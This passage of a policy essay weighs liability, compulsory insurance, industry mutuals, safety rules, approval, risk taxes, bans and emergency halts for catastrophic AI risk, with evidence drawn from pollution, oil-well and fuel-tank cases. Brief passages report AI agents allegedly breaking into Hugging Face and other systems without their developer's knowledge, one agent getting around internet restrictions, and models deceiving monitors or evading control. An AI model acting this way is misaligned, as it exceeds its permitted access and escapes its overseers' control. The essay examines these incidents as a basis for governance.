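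F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

F is the total funding and each c is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives $4 million, the square root is 2 and its square is 4, so the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. If five developers each give $4 million, the square roots add up to 10 and the square of that is 100, so the project receives $100 million.

| Developers contributing | Each gives | Private total | Government adds | Project receives |
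|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 5 | $4 million | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |

Quadratic financing would solve the earlier example, in which a $100 million research project would save each of five developers $30 million but none would pay for it alone. Each developer would have to give only $4 million. If one kept its $4 million, the project's funding would fall by $36 million to $64 million, and that developer might lose its own $30 million benefit.

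The method is easy to cheat. A developer that wanted $100 million for its project could get it by splitting a $20 million contribution equally among five companies it secretly controlled. Two developers could also agree to support each other's projects just to collect the government's money. Trout acknowledges both problems and says the scheme would need defences against them. Both kinds of cheating should be easier to detect among a few well-known companies than among thousands of strangers.

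### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the remainder before taxpayers do. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails, by making other insurers pay its customers' claims.

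In the trillion-dollar example, the developer and its insurer could pay $110 billion, which leaves $890 billion for the rest of the industry to pay. Suppose there are four other developers and they can afford it.

| | Pays after the catastrophe | Gains if the $300 million precaution halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that caused it, and its insurer | $110 billion | $55 million |
| Four other developers together | $890 billion | $445 million |
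| Total | $1 trillion | $500 million |

The industry as a whole now gains as much from the precaution as society does. But the developer that has to take the precaution gains no more than before, so its rivals would have to pay for it or pressure the developer to take it. Friedman thinks developers would watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

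Something like this happened in nuclear power, where all the owners contribute to the industry pool and an accident at one plant turns the public against the rest. Trout describes an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

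AI developers may find this harder. A utility doesn't lose customers by letting an engineer from another utility look at its reactor, but AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. If a developer's share depends only on its size, being careful also won't reduce that share much. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of harm, the whole industry could be as unable to pay as a single company.

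A developer might also take more risks if its rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the developer had run out of money. He then considers an exception for a developer that is, for example, close to a safety breakthrough, because its failure could make everyone less safe. Many developers would probably claim to be in that position.

### Do insurers make anyone safer?

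All of these plans except the state fund and Friedman's rely partly on private insurers to make developers more careful. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a simple model of when this happens. Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on safety but spends only $60 million, because it is racing its rivals and could not pay for the worst accidents anyway. If it buys insurance, it might cut this to $50 million because the insurer will now pay for many of its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer then inspects the developer, sets conditions and offers discounts. If these raise spending to $80 million, insurance has made the public safer, but if they raise it only to $55 million, the public would have been better off without insurance.

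Trout thinks insurers do the most good where incentives were worst to begin with. For AI, that means catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers already push developers to fix faults that affect them. He also thinks insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones. For these reasons, he favours one kind of insurance mandate over another.

| | Mandate he expects to fail | Mandate he recommends |
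|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, with catastrophes often excluded | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for weapons or infrastructure |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including the developer's own subsidiary | An independent insurer with a strong financial rating |

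The requirement in the last row would stop a company such as Google from buying its cover from a subsidiary that insures nobody else, because such a subsidiary would provide no independent check. Weil's version, by contrast, lets a developer with enough capital insure itself.

No insurer sells the cover that Trout wants developers to buy. Insurers told him that a few hundred million dollars of it might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit, at least twenty times the rate for a nuclear site. He expects that none would sell more than about $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if developers did not. Nuclear power has both a mutual, which insures the plants themselves, and a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public.

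Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) do not expect liability insurers to price AI risks in a way that makes developers safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, they base this on the history of insurance against hacking. Those insurers struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones and set premiums largely by a company's size and industry, so a company that improved its security might pay no less. After an attack, some insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, in case the findings became evidence of negligence in a lawsuit. As a result, the company did not learn how to prevent the next attack.

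Trout, who now works for an AI insurer, accepts much of this but replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make this login check standard.

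He adds that even crude premiums are useful. If an insurer charges by how many people use a model, the developer has no extra reason to make the model safer, but does have a reason to release it less widely. And under strict liability, lawyers would have less to gain by hiding evidence of negligence.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation, while the government's latest estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001 they covered it in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good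 at pricing dangers they have thought about and very bad at pricing the others, though he doubts that governments do any better.

Insurers can price a danger correctly without reducing it. Insurance against hacking has been profitable in most years, partly because the policies exclude many catastrophes, so the profits do not show that customers became safer. Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. But the federal regulator also licenses and inspects these plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would have happened without insurers. The evidence is better for oil wells and underground fuel tanks, where compulsory insurance seems to have reduced pollution.

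The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trout agrees with the sceptics that an ordinary insurance market would do little about AI catastrophes, and he says they accept that mutuals and specialised insurers can reduce losses. He does not claim that insurance could replace regulation.

An insurer is most useful when someone already knows what precautions a customer should take. For example, it could require a developer to supervise its agents closely during hacking tests, which OpenAI allegedly failed to do before the Hugging Face breach. But no one has found a reliable way to make agents behave when nobody is watching, so an insurer can't require developers to use one. Trout expects a mutual to pay for that kind of research, since its members would share the benefit. However, if a mutual had sold a $2 billion policy against a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year,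 halving that chance would save it only $1 million a year in expected claims.

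## What did liability do in other dangerous industries?

No study shows that liability has ever prevented an unprecedented catastrophe. Economists can measure its effect only on harms that happen often, such as pollution and leaking fuel tanks. The most useful studies compare what companies did before and after the law changed how much they could lose.

### Polluters with less to lose

Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a toxic site must pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. The average clean-up of a major site costs $43 million, which can be more than a small subsidiary is worth. Before 1998, federal courts in some regions made a parent company pay if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to. Courts in other regions did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled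 in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent has to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used the ruling as a natural experiment. It compared plants in regions where parent companies had just gained protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. The data come from reports that plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies sent to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1994 and 2003. In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% in the first group relative to the second. Plants with no parent company showed no such rise, so a regional change affecting all plants is an unlikely explanation.

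The plants made 15–17% fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution, while their production did not rise. Most of the increase in pollution came from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, as Shavell's theory predicts, because the parent's protection from liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, which makes an average percentage change hard to interpret.

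This is good evidence that companies take less care when someone else will bear the largest losses. It is also some evidence against the worry that executives ignore verdicts years away, since Superfund bills can take decades to arrive.

The ruling also matters for estimates of how much AI companies could pay. Alphabet has hundreds of billions of dollars, but that wealth deters a risky release only if victims can collect from it. A company that put its most dangerous models in a subsidiary might shield most of its assets from victims' claims, unless a statute made the parent liable too.

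### Moving the danger to a smaller company

A large manufacturer can also avoid damages by buying the dangerous part of a job from a small company instead of doing it in-house. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. By the time the workers sue, the small company may have few assets or may no longer exist.

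Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a rise in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. They estimated, in a widely quoted figure, that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The evidence is indirect, because a count of new companies does not show why anyone founded them. Other changes may also have given large companies a reason to send dangerous work elsewhere, such as the opening of the federal workplace safety agency in 1971.

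A developer would find it hard to move the training of a frontier model to a company with no money, because training costs too much. Using the model costs less, so the developer could license it to a thinly funded start-up that runs risky agents and would go bankrupt if they caused a disaster. Trout's proposal to make the developer exclusively liable would stop it from avoiding liability this way. Ordinary negligence law might not, if a court decided that only the start-up had been careless.

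### Texas oil wells

An oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater unless somebody plugs it once it stops producing. If the operator goes out of business first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state may have to pay. Texas tried to solve this problem by making companies provide money in advance. It already required some producers to provide cash, a letter of credit or a bond (a guarantee from a financial company), and a 2001 law extended that requirement to all producers.

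A producer with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. That would be trivial for a large oil company, but the smallest fifth of Texas producers each had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. They had to persuade someone to guarantee the $25,000, though they did not need the full amount in cash.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effect of requiring producers to have bonds. Each producer had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, in a month that the state had assigned, so he could compare producers that already had bonds with others that did not need them yet.

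| | Before the requirement | After it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers: share leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of producers: share leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Orphan wells left by departing producers | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |

Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69%. Boomhower checked these results against Louisiana, which had no such change in the law, and still found a 51% fall in blowouts. Blowouts are the closest thing in the study to a sudden disaster, but he couldn't reliably match them to individual producers, so the fall does not prove that the newly bonded companies became more careful.

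Some of the improvement came from companies leaving the market. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left, and production shifted to larger companies that obeyed the rules. Small producers that stayed also cut their output by about 5%.

Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect in AI by removing developers that no insurer will cover. It is less clear whether the remaining developers would be safer. Large Texas producers had better records than small ones, but nobody has shown this for AI developers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the largest. Boomhower's result also depends on companies being small enough for $25,000 to matter to them. To have the same effect on a company worth $1.4 trillion, the required coverage would have to be far larger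 than any policy on sale.

The bonds also did not stay adequate. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so a $25,000 bond covers about 1% to 13% of the cost of plugging ten wells. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states, found that in 11 of them the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. By April 2026, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to *Texas Is Lousy With Podunk Oil Wells, Creating Headaches for Landowners* (Mother Jones, 2026).

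Producers can still pass their old wells to smaller companies, as Ringleb and Wiggins would expect. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a transfer, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had stayed with the same operator. Some of these sales are legitimate, since a small company with low costs can keep a poor well producing for longer. But an AI insurance law would need to anticipate sales meant to escape liability, perhaps by keeping the original developer liable after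 it sells or licenses a model.

### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks that can leak into the water supply. Federal rules issued in 1988 require tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, usually with at least $1 million of cover. As the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* explains, owners can buy a private policy or join a state-run fund.

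*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) compares compulsory insurance for tank owners with two other policies. Fines after a leak fail when a small company goes bankrupt instead of paying. Maintenance rules fail when the regulator can't afford to inspect every tank. Checking that an owner has insurance is much easier than inspecting the tank, and the insurer then has a reason to inspect it. The paper concludes that insurance reduced leaks.

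*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, a companion study by Yin, Kunreuther and a co-author, measures the effect using fourteen years of records on individual sites. These included sites in Michigan, which closed its state fund in the 1990s and left owners to buy private policies. The switch reduced tank leaks by more than 20%, preventing more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saving over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage. Private insurers had made leak-prone tanks expensive to keep, so owners closed or replaced their worst ones.

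Both groups of tank owners had insurance, so the companion study is about how to price insurance, not whether to require it. It supports Trout's view that a government scheme should charge riskier companies more. But the risk from a tank is much easier to price than the risk from a frontier model, because an insurer can ask about a tank's age and material, and thousands of past leaks show how much each affects the risk.

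The history of the tank market gives some reason to think that insurers' current retreat from AI may be temporary. When the government first proposed the rules on cover, only two companies were insuring tanks, and they covered about 15% of those in the country. At least six others had left the market, according to GAO's *Availability of Insurance for Petroleum Underground Storage Tanks*. Yet by the time Michigan closed its fund, owners could buy private policies. But those policies covered losses of about a million dollars, and tanks mostly leaked one at a time, whereas insurers fear that a fault in a widely used AI model could cause many losses at once.

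### Why the studies cannot reach catastrophes

A researcher can detect a 20% fall in leaks because there are thousands of leaks to count. Suppose instead that 20 AI developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that liability would halve it. The chance of no catastrophe in 20 years would be 67% without liability and 82% with it. Since that is the most likely result either way, 20 years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether liability had reduced the risk.

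The alternative is to extrapolate from common harms to rare ones. Chemical plants, oil producers and petrol stations all responded to what they expected to pay, so it is reasonable to expect companies to do the same for rare harms. The extrapolation is much weaker support for the claim that AI developers would invent new precautions, because the companies in these studies mostly bought better equipment, replaced old tanks or left the industry.

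The Texas and fuel-tank results support Weil's proposal to require insurance, and the pollution results support his diagnosis of the problem. None of the studies tests his main remedy for harms too large to pay for, punitive damages for near misses, which have no track record in any industry.

### Childhood vaccines

Liability can also drive useful products off the market. The standard American example is the DTP vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In the early 1980s, many parents came to believe that the whooping-cough component had caused seizures and permanent brain damage in their children. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine product-liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the third, Lederle, estimated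 that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of DTP vaccine, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. By 1986 the company was charging $11.40 a dose and setting aside about $8 of that for liability.

Vaccines are a clear example of Ramakrishnan's point about benefits that a company isn't paid for. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect other children, but those children's parents don't pay the manufacturer for that protection.

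Congress responded to the lawsuits with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since 1988, families have had to apply first to a federal compensation programme, which pays without proof that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose funds the programme, which pays $250,000 for a death. Families who reject the outcome can still sue, but the act limits what they can claim, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Lawsuits over DTP fell sharply once the programme opened. Shortages of several childhood vaccines returned in 2001 and 2002 despite this protection, so liability was not the only threat to supply.

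The vaccine case is only limited evidence of how liability would affect AI companies. Later research largely failed to support the claim that the DTP vaccine caused lasting brain damage, and found that many of the children had genetic forms of epilepsy. The manufacturers were therefore mostly facing liability for harm they probably had not caused, which deterrence cannot justify. Under Weil's scheme, AI companies could similarly have to pay for risks they had not created if juries greatly overestimated the risk of catastrophe. But vaccines were a small business that large drug companies could abandon at little cost, whereas frontier AI is the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They would be more likely to raise prices, restrict features or lobby for protection than to leave the market.

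A compensation fund on the vaccine model would also do little to make AI safer. The vaccine tax depends on how many diseases a dose prevents, so a manufacturer pays the same amount however safe its vaccine is. Congress could accept that because vaccines already needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration before sale.

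## How does liability compare with licensing, safety rules and a halt?

An American drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a vaccine, but a frontier AI developer can release a model without approval. Whether the law should change that depends partly on how much lawsuits can reduce the risk. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between liability after an accident and rules set before one: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

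### Shavell's tests applied to frontier AI

Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage when companies know more than officials about a danger and how to reduce it. Frontier developers usually do, because they train the models and employ most of the experts. But a government may know more about which pathogens a hostile state is studying, and an agency that received reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single developer would see. The developers' knowledge also protects the public only if they keep looking for danger, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability discourages them from looking.

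A company's limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation to liability. In the trillion-dollar example, plaintiffs could collect at most $110 billion. A rule that requires a precaution and penalises companies for ignoring it doesn't depend on what a company could pay after a catastrophe.

A company might escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Weil expects most harm from AI to be more concentrated and traceable than the harm from carbon dioxide, and he is probably right about an attack on a power grid. But OpenAI's agents allegedly carried out several dozen hacks without the company's knowledge, and nobody could bring a lawsuit after human extinction. If the choice depends on whether companies can escape lawsuits, liability is better suited to many moderate harms and regulation to the largest.

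Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts cost money only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. The saving is large when there are millions of drivers to supervise, but there are only a few frontier developers. The $300 million precaution in the trillion-dollar example prevents $500 million in expected harm, a net gain of $200 million, so an agency that cost $200 million a year would pay for itself by securing one such precaution a year. Trials over Weil's punitive damages would also be expensive, because rival experts would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

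The developers' knowledge is a strong reason to use liability, and administrative cost is a weak one. The other two tests become stronger reasons for regulation as the possible harm grows. Shavell found that many dangerous activities give mixed results like this, and concluded that society should often use both systems.

The table compares liability, including Weil's punitive damages, with five alternatives. Any of them can be too strict or too lax, and the fourth column lists the main harm from each mistake.

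| Policy | What the state must know | When it acts | Who bears the cost of error | A first and final catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | What happened, and how large a risk lay behind it | After someone is hurt | Developers if awards are too high, the public if too low | Weak deterrence unless near misses are likely |
| Safety rules and fines | Which precautions work | Before harm | Developers and customers if too strict, the public if too lax | Prevents it only if a rule covers the cause |
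| Audits and disclosure | What to ask for | Before harm | The public if the reports miss the danger | May give warning, but does not stop it |
| Approval before release | Whether this model is safe enough | Before release | Users if it refuses a good model, the public if it approves a bad one | Can prevent it, except during internal use |
| Tax on risk | How likely and how large the harm is | Before training or release | Developers if too high, the public if too low | Charges for it without a near miss |
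| Ban on development | Where the dangerous level of capability begins | Before training | Everyone who would have benefited | Prevents it if every country complies |

### Rules, audits and approval

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of safety rules backed by fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce what the act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

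A fine like this could persuade the developer in the trillion-dollar example to take the $300 million precaution. Suppose the developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion, so the largest fine is $1.2 billion. The precaution already saves the developer and its insurer $55 million in expected damages, so the expected fine for skipping it has to be at least $245 million. That requires about a 1 in 5 chance of being caught and fined the maximum. The fine can apply even if no accident happens, and it is small enough for the developer to pay.

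But the regulator has to know that the precaution works. The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, and developers still make many decisions themselves. Weil says regulators will probably make some rules too strict and others too lax. He adds that developers would probably follow the clearly worthwhile rules anyway if they expected to be liable. That claim fails for harms too large to pay for. In the example, the $300 million precaution is clearly worthwhile, but the developer refuses it unless punitive damages for near misses work as Weil intends.

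Disclosure laws demand less of officials. Ramakrishnan explains that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their procedures for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, including a cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Trahan's office describes this bill, SB 315, as closely related to California's law in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act.

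Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require developers to report several kinds of incident even if nobody was hurt, including the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Weil's formula awards nothing for a near miss with no compensable harm, such as the attempt on the University of New Mexico's library, and mandatory reporting would fill that gap. But reporting a problem does not make anyone fix it. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

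The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also create a market in outside inspectors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

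This test applies to the model as a whole, so a model could pass even if its developer had left out a worthwhile precaution. Suppose the model in the trillion-dollar example would bring $2 billion of benefits. Its expected harm is $1 billion, so on a literal reading of the test it would pass without the $300 million precaution. A jury in a negligence case would consider the missing precaution directly, but only after someone had been hurt.

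The United States does not require approval before an AI model is released. The closest measure is an executive order President Trump signed in mid-2026, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call (2026). Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review their models before release.

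When officials can't tell whether a model is safe, a compulsory approval system keeps it off the market, while safety rules let the developer release the model if it complies with them. Weil's objection that regulators have no adequate list of precautions is therefore weaker against compulsory approval, because an agency can refuse a model without knowing how to fix it.

A licensing agency still has to decide how much evidence is enough. If it required the millions of tests needed to show that a dangerous failure is very rare, it might not approve any very capable model. Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

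### A tax on risk

Weil rejects a tax on AI risk because nobody can say how much risk a particular decision by a developer adds. His punitive damages have the same problem. In his drug trial example, the jury awards $2 billion because it believes that is the expected harm from the risk the developer took. A government with the same estimate would set the tax at $2 billion, so any error in the estimate would distort the tax and the damages equally.

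Liability is clearly better for harms that victims can prove and developers can pay for. If a model does $10 million of damage, the court awards $10 million without having to estimate how likely the accident was. This advantage disappears with uninsurable risks, because there is no completed harm to measure. Weil argues that a jury would still know more than a regulator, because the way a system failed gives new information about how risky it was to deploy.

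A tax also covers dangers that produce no near miss, and developers pay it while they still have money. Trout's proposed fee on training runs is an example, though it would reward precautions only if the government measured both precautions and computing power. A government that used both a tax and punitive damages would have to deduct one from the other, or developers would pay twice for the same risk.

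### A ban on development

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their summary defines superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities, or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

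To decide on a ban, a government needs to judge whether the expected harm is greater than the benefits, which doesn't require an exact estimate of the risk. If human extinction is valued at a loss of $80 quadrillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it has an expected cost of $80 trillion. That is more than half of what the world produces in a year, and few models could be worth that much. A 1 in 1 million chance has an expected cost of $80 billion, and a ban might then give up more in benefits than it prevented in harm.

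The line is also hard to draw because a model can outperform people at mathematics and still fail at simple tasks, and developers would have to predict its abilities before training it. If the line is set too low, patients may go without treatments that a safe model would have helped discover.

A ban does not depend on survivors who can sue or a company that can pay, so it is the most direct way to deal with a first catastrophe that might also be the last. But an American ban would not stop developers elsewhere. Weil writes that no set of rules would ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable systems, "short of enforcing a global ban" on models beyond a certain capability. He means this as a criticism of prescriptive regulation, but it also matters for his own scheme, because punitive damages can make developers pay in full for only the smallest risks of extinction.

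A "moratorium" on AI can mean a halt to building certain models, but American politicians also use the word for a ban on state laws that regulate AI companies. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The power to halt one model

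Several American proposals would let the government halt a particular model without banning a whole class of models. This would help in some cases where lawsuits can't. When the police stop a plot to release a pathogen, for example, there is no plaintiff, but the government might have enough evidence to halt the model that helped plan it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

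The bill's threshold for a halt may be lower than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material, so the secretary could arguably halt a model because the risk exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. The bill gives no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether the 1 in 1,000 chance in the trillion-dollar example would be enough.

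The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. No court could review the provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

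*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with similar thresholds. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The model could keep running until the judge decided, whereas the FRONTIER Act stops it while the developer and the government argue. A needless halt costs the developer some revenue, but a needless delay could kill people, so stopping the model first makes more sense when the danger really is imminent. Anthropic's version gives better protection against a secretary who wants to punish a company for political reasons.

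Both drafts would also take power away from the government. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would similarly bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. The government has already used export controls, under a different law, to do something close to suspending a model. The News reports that the controls halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July after the government lifted them.

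A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill was a response to the Hugging Face breach but might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside structured testing. The FRONTIER Act does better on the first limit because it also covers internal use.

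Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verifiers, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. This is sensible, because a model that sometimes deceives its monitors may need another month of work long before an emergency order is warranted.

Developers can also stop on their own. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Outsiders can't tell how much fear of lawsuits contributed to either decision.

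A company that pauses voluntarily may lose ground to rivals that don't. That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and WLRN reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Each might accept a slowdown that bound everyone but still refuse to slow down first. The September accord between Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies doesn't solve this problem, because it is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

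None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without her Republican co-author. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump will still be president.

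### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms. According to Weil, they also worried that courts would develop the law too slowly, that irrational developers would press ahead despite the threat of damages, and that strict liability might hinder innovation.

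Weil answered that legislation could settle the rules early and that compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker, the insurer. He also argued that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would. Damages depend on the harm a developer causes or risks, while an agency has to estimate the costs and benefits of every rule it writes.

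Weil's opponents suggested the Price-Anderson Act, which limits nuclear operators' liability, as a possible model. Weil thinks this model makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, not to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He adds that regulators know how to make nuclear reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers and their insurers to keep bearing the risk of the worst losses. This is a good argument against limiting liability but a weaker one against regulation itself. The nuclear record he cites partly supports both sides, because American plants became very safe but, in Weil's view, the rules almost entirely stopped the industry from growing.

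The two sides were partly comparing different things. Weil defended a reformed tort law, but the Supreme Court's decisions on punitive damages are an obstacle to his reform. His opponents preferred a regulatory system that Congress had not created either.

By 2026, Ramakrishnan had concluded that advance regulation was "urgently required", because the threat of damages deters too little when the harm would bankrupt the developer, and it can discourage developers from looking for danger. He thinks relying mainly on penalties after the event will become increasingly untenable as models become more dangerous.

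He would require developers to investigate and reduce their own risks under outside supervision. This partly avoids Weil's objection that officials don't know which precautions work, because an official can order an investigation without knowing what it will find. But somebody still has to decide whether the developer has reduced the risk enough, and Weil's objection applies to that decision. This kind of regulation is strongest at finding dangers, while liability is strongest at making developers look for new ways to reduce the dangers whose damages they could pay.

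### Using both

Regulation can make lawsuits easier to win. If a developer has to publish its safety procedures, an injured person can show that it ignored them. If it has to report incidents, more victims may learn whose system harmed them. But the FRONTIER Act would exempt the verifiers' reports to the government from public-records requests, so a plaintiff might have to sue before she could see them.

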